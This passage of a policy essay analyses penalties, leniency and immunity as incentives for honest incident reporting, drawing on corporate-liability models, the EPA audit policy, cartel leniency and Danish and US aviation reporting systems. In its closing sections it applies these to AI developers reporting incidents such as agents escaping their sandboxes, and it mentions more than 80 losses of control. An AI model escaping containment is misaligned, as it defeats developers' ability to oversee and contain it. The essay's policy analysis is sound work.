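| 90% | $5.6 million | $0.6 million |

A regulator that raises the chance of catching a lie from 10 to 30 percent, perhaps by demanding raw data or running its own tests, cuts the penalty needed to deter lying by about three quarters. Existing fines are often far smaller than the penalties required in the upper rows. In the $50 million example, a penalty the size of Cruise's $500,000 criminal fine would make honesty more profitable only for a company more than 99 percent sure that its lie would be discovered.

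The company can also file nothing. Suppose the law sets a penalty of $1 million for a missing report and $120 million for a false one, and the regulator has a 30 percent chance of learning the truth either way. An honest report costs the company $50 million, which it also bears if the regulator learns the truth. A false report then costs $51 million on average, and filing nothing costs about $15 million, so the company files nothing. Raising the penalty for false reports further would not change that, and it could leave the regulator knowing less, since a misleading report at least reveals that something happened. US law outside the medical device industry tends to punish false reports more heavily than missing ones.

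### What the arithmetic leaves out

The company's lawyers may honestly doubt whether an event is reportable. If they think a court is only 50 percent likely to find that the company had a duty to report, the expected extra penalty is halved. At a 30 percent chance of discovery, L must then exceed $233 million instead of $117 million to deter concealment. Clarifying a vague definition of reportable events can therefore deter concealment as much as doubling the fine.

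Concern for its reputation can push a company to lie or to report honestly. Bad publicity is often a large part of C, so it gives companies a reason to lie. But a company whose lie comes out loses people's trust on top of the original embarrassment. That loss should be heaviest for a company whose customers can't test the product themselves and have to take its word on safety.

The model also treats the company as one person. An engineer whose mistake caused the failure may lose his job if the company reports it honestly. If the company lies, the lie may come out only after he has left, and shareholders will pay the fine. A larger fine on the company may therefore not deter him. A small risk of prison for lying might, but a risk of prison for the original mistake would give him another reason to lie.

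The calculation changes again once a company has lied. If the law punishes a company that confesses as heavily as one that gets caught, confessing costs C + L for certain, while continuing the lie has an expected cost of p(C + L). The second is lower unless discovery is certain, so the company will confess only if the law offers it something in return. VW was in roughly this position in 2014.

### A discount for confessing

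The standard analysis of such an offer is *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In its model, people can gain by committing a harmful act, and an authority examines a random share p of the population. Each examination costs money, and anyone it exposes pays a penalty s. The authority then offers a smaller penalty r, with no examination, to anyone who confesses. People accept the offer if r is no more than p × s. Setting r to the cost of honesty C and s to C + L gives the condition for a company to report truthfully.

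Their main result is that the authority should set r equal to p × s. Anyone considering the harmful act then expects to pay the same as before, so the offer does not encourage more people to commit it, and the authority no longer spends money finding those who confess.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break a rule. Inspectors visit 30 percent of the companies each year at $100,000 a visit, or $30 million in total, and a company they catch pays $10 million. The regulator then offers to settle for $3 million with any company that comes forward. If all 200 accept, inspectors visit 30 percent of the other 800, and the cost falls to $24 million. The average penalty stays the same, because the lawbreakers pay $3 million for certain instead of facing a 30 percent chance of paying $10 million.

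In the model, every guilty company confesses, so inspectors visit only innocent ones. The visits are still necessary, because without them p would fall to zero and no company would have a reason to confess. A legislature looking for savings could easily mistake them for waste and cut them.

Kaplow and Shavell wrote mostly about people who choose to do harm, but they noted that their analysis also covers a firm that takes precautions against pollution leaks and reports any that occur. An AI developer that reports an escaped agent is in much the same position.

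The result depends on two assumptions that often fail for incident reports. One is that the authority controls the full cost of confessing. A regulator can waive its own fine, but it can't prevent lawsuits, lost customers or another agency's penalties. The Justice Department's leniency policy likewise reduces only the part of the cost that prosecutors control. If the rest of the cost exceeds p × s, a company will keep quiet whatever the regulator offers.

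The simplest version of the model also assumes that a confession is complete. There is only one act to confess, and the authority never examines people who confess. Cruise reported its crash but left out the dragging. A regulator that checked only companies that had filed nothing would encourage the rest to file incomplete reports, so it has to check some reports too.

### Why a company might stop looking

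The law professor Jennifer Arlen argues in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company can pay more in fines if it searches for wrongdoing among its staff, because it is liable even for employees' crimes it tried to prevent. The search deters some crimes, but it also produces records and witnesses that help prosecutors discover the crimes that still happen. The company's fines rise if the second effect is larger than the first.

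Suppose employees commit ten crimes a year, prosecutors discover 10 percent of them, and the company is fined $50 million for each discovery. It expects to pay $50 million a year. It then starts an audit programme, which cuts the number of crimes to six but raises the chance of discovery to 30 percent. The company now expects 1.8 discoveries and $90 million in fines a year. The audits prevent four crimes but raise the company's expected fines by $40 million, in addition to the auditors' salaries.

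A heavier fine makes this worse. If each discovery costs $100 million, the company expects to pay $100 million without audits and $180 million with them, which doubles its incentive not to audit. Discounting the fine for companies that audit works better. In the original example, a 45 percent discount would be just enough to make auditing worthwhile, again ignoring the salaries.

US law had moved in this direction by the late 1990s. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) noted that lawmakers, particularly in criminal law, were replacing strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability when it acts to deter wrongdoing. Arlen also supports keeping corporate prosecutions. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, she defended them against the view, common among economists, that a fine is the same whether a criminal or civil court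 imposes it.

It is hard to test how often her problem arises, because companies don't disclose the audits they decide against. But AI developers could plausibly face it, because better monitoring finds more escapes, and each one may have to be reported or may lead to a claim in a lawsuit. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and a developer with worse logs could truthfully have admitted to fewer.

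### Polluters who reported themselves

The best measurements of self-reporting come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. Since 1995, the agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that promptly disclose a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) says the agency also gives a "loose assurance" that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or might have posed an imminent danger. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

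An earlier study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection, an enforcement action or a programme of closer scrutiny. The 2008 version, *Coerced Confessions*, also found more disclosure where facilities had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both results fit the models, in which a company confesses when it expects to get caught and when confessing carries little penalty.

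*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but were found to have broken environmental law.

The choice of comparison group may explain this. Regulators had already caught the companies in that group, presumably often through inspections, so those companies would have had many inspections even if inspections also pushed others to confess. A study that Toffel and Short cite partly avoided this problem by measuring inspections across whole industries and regions, and found that companies in heavily inspected ones were more likely to disclose. On balance, the evidence suggests that enforcement encourages confession, but none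 of these studies assigned inspections at random, and regulators tend to inspect companies they already suspect.

The 551-company study found that companies tended to use the policy for reporting violations, such as a missing form, more than for serious emissions or permit violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, listed reasons why a company might not find the policy worth using. The discount does not apply to the part of the fine that recovers what the company saved by breaking the law, and companies could not be sure how the agency would treat criminal cases. The policy's record is therefore good evidence that companies will admit to minor violations, but little evidence on whether one would admit to something like the dragging of a pedestrian, which the policy would have excluded anyway.

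Toffel and Short then studied what happened after a disclosure, using facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. After facilities disclosed, regulators inspected them less often, especially those with good records, and their compliance improved. Inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations, which could account for some of the improvement. In the version published in 2011, they also found better environmental performance, which depends less on how often inspectors visit. However, companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to clean up.

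In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short said that companies that promise to police themselves comply better only under certain conditions. Her 2010 paper with Toffel found that companies kept the promise more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor records were less likely to keep it. These findings are a problem for prosecutors, who usually extract such promises from companies with poor records and under an explicit threat.

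### Cartels

Leniency has probably worked best against price-fixing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has offered full immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) fitted a model of cartel behaviour to 20 years of federal price-fixing cases and estimated that the policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62 percent and cut the formation rate by 59 percent. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so both figures depend heavily on the model.

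The policy works partly because several companies share the secret, and each has to worry that another will confess first. A company that misdescribes its own incident has no other company to worry about, but a victim, an outside tester or an unhappy employee might expose it. A law that protected or paid those people would put the company under similar pressure.

### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. The threat of punishment had not obviously changed in those two years, so the drop is fairly clear evidence that exposure alone, and not just fear of punishment, can stop people from reporting.

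Air traffic controllers had been keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked for an explanation. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the country's reporting rules. Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and airports must report, and anyone who fails to can face a fine. A person who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and discipline for what the report reveals. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. Employers can still retrain controllers or remove them from duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment.

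The number of reports at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose sharply, according to figures in the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

| | Year before the law | First year under the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic control | 15 | 980 |
| Losses of separation | 15 | 40 to 50 |

The often-cited rise from 15 reports to 980 exaggerates the effect of immunity. Reports of losses of separation, which controllers had good reason to hide, roughly tripled. Most of the other 900 or so reports covered less serious events, such as technical faults and small departures from procedure, which hardly anyone had reported before. The tripling is still impressive, and it involved the events that had been riskiest for controllers to report honestly.

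The law introduced immunity and secrecy, but also a duty to report. At the same time, Naviair ran a briefing campaign and promised controllers feedback on every report. The Danish figures cannot show how much each of these changes contributed. Nor do they show that reporting improves when all punishment is removed, because the law also introduced a fine for not reporting.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, covers the whole industry. Flight reports, which come mostly from pilots, rose by more than 75 percent after the law took effect. If they had stayed at half their 1996 level until then, the increase would have brought them nearly back to where they were in 1996. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700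 a year up to early 2007, so the increase lasted.

Some of the reports led to improvements. Many concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway it should not be on. Analysts traced the problem mainly to private flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a campaign, and reported incursions by private aircraft fell from a peak of 52 a year to nine in 2006. The total number of reports held steady, so the fall probably reflects fewer incursions rather than less interest in reporting.

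Report counts from other countries need similar care. skeyes' *Safety culture* shows that Belgian air traffic control receives ten times as many reports per flight movement as in 2010, but attributes part of a 62 percent jump in 2016 to a European regulation that widened the list of reportable events. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) says that every system that moved to confidential reporting saw a huge increase in reports. But people are more likely to write about the moves that worked.

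### Fifty years of reports to NASA

The United States built its system after a crash that a warning could have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing 92 people, because the crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

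The FAA asked NASA to run the new Aviation Safety Reporting System because pilots might not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and returns the part of the form with their name as a receipt. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system has received more than 2.3 million reports since April 1976 and now generally gets over 10,000 a month.

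The receipt is valuable. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a person who reported it to NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets the conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
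- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

A pilot who strays into closed airspace therefore has good reason to report it that evening, in case a radar operator noticed. In terms of the model, reporting honestly has almost no downside and protects the pilot if the violation is discovered.

About 42 percent of reports involve no rule-breaking, according to AOPA, an association of private pilots, so many people file simply because they think something is unsafe, not to gain immunity. The total number of reports does not show how many people would have reported without the waiver. By 2004 nobody had properly evaluated the system's effect either. A congressional watchdog found that year that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for doing so.

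### Forgiving the event and punishing the lie

None of these systems forgives everything, and they differ on whether they withhold protection from a false report.

| System | Accidents | Deliberate or reckless acts | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2001 law | No protection | No protection for sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse | Not among the published exceptions |
| NASA's reporting system | NASA passes the report, with the name, to accident investigators | No waiver for deliberate violations, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department | Not among the published exceptions |
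| FAA programme for airline employees | No separate exception | No protection | No protection |
| New Zealand's mandatory reports | Covered | No protection if the person caused "unnecessary danger" | No protection |

The FAA's programme for employees is the clearest example of a single system that excuses an incident but punishes lying about it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), pilots, mechanics and other staff report to a committee that includes the company, the FAA and usually the union. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, who may have to complete extra training. But the committee must exclude a report that appears to involve "intentional falsification", which means a knowingly false statement about a material fact and does not include mistakes or inadvertent omissions.

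An employee who reports an honest mistake has little to fear from the programme, but one who lies loses immunity and also gives the FAA evidence to use against them. When the committee excludes a report because the employee was reckless, the FAA can learn only basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and must build its case from other evidence. When the committee excludes a report for falsification, the FAA can use the whole report and the committee's interviews as evidence, and can refer the case to law enforcement.

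This design is consistent with the economic models. Immunity for the event lowers C and a penalty for the lie raises L, both of which make honesty more attractive, and a regulator can do both at once. The design only works if people can tell whether their conduct is protected or punishable. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's report that aviation organisations had judged only about 10 percent of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

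New Zealand's aviation regulator promised to act only against recklessness, but the law still punished carelessness that endangered a flight. The regulator thought this was why many people hesitated to report.

European law leaves a similar doubt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) extended protected reporting across the bloc, and Denmark now handles its reports under it. The version the UK kept after leaving, *Protection of the information source*, bars the regulator from bringing proceedings over inadvertent breaches that it knows about only from reports. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. It is also "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a pilot in a country with a broad crime of endangering aircraft cannot rely on it completely.

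### From pilots to AI developers

No published study seems to have measured whether penalties or immunity change what AI developers report. Aviation is an imperfect model because its protections for reporting mainly cover individuals. A controller who reports a near miss risks his licence and his job, and the government can largely remove those risks by law. A developer that reports an escaped agent also risks lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price.

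The FAA separately forgoes enforcement against companies that detect, disclose and promptly correct their own violations. It may accept a company's disclosure even if the agency has already learned of the violation from an employee's report. This policy is more generous than the Justice Department's leniency and suits incident reporting better, because a company would not have to worry that an employee's honest report had ended its chance of leniency.

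Aviation's immunity is strongest for events that hurt nobody, and Denmark and NASA both exclude accidents. Immunity on those terms would not have covered Cruise's crash, and it probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim. But it could cover an agent that gets out of its sandbox and does no damage, the kind of incident developers have the least reason to publicise. If immunity cut the cost of honestly reporting such an escape from $50 million to $5 million, the extra penalty needed to deter concealment at a 30 percent chance of discovery would fall from $117 million to about $12 million, which is much closer to what legislatures have been willing to impose.

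However, confidentiality may also lower the chance of catching a lie. Suppose it halves the cost of honesty to $25 million but also halves the chance of discovery to 15 percent. Lying then becomes more attractive than before, and the extra penalty needed to deter it rises to about $142 million.

Aviation partly avoids this problem because several people usually witness the same event. In Denmark both the pilot and the controller must report a near miss, and a controller whose mistake appears in the pilot's report keeps his immunity only if he reported it too. If an employee's report mentions a colleague, the FAA's committee can invite the colleague to file his own, and it refers the case if he does not. An AI developer may be the only witness to what happened on its servers. A reporting system for developers would need to get accounts from other witnesses, for example by requiring outside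 testers and the owners of affected systems to report to the same office.
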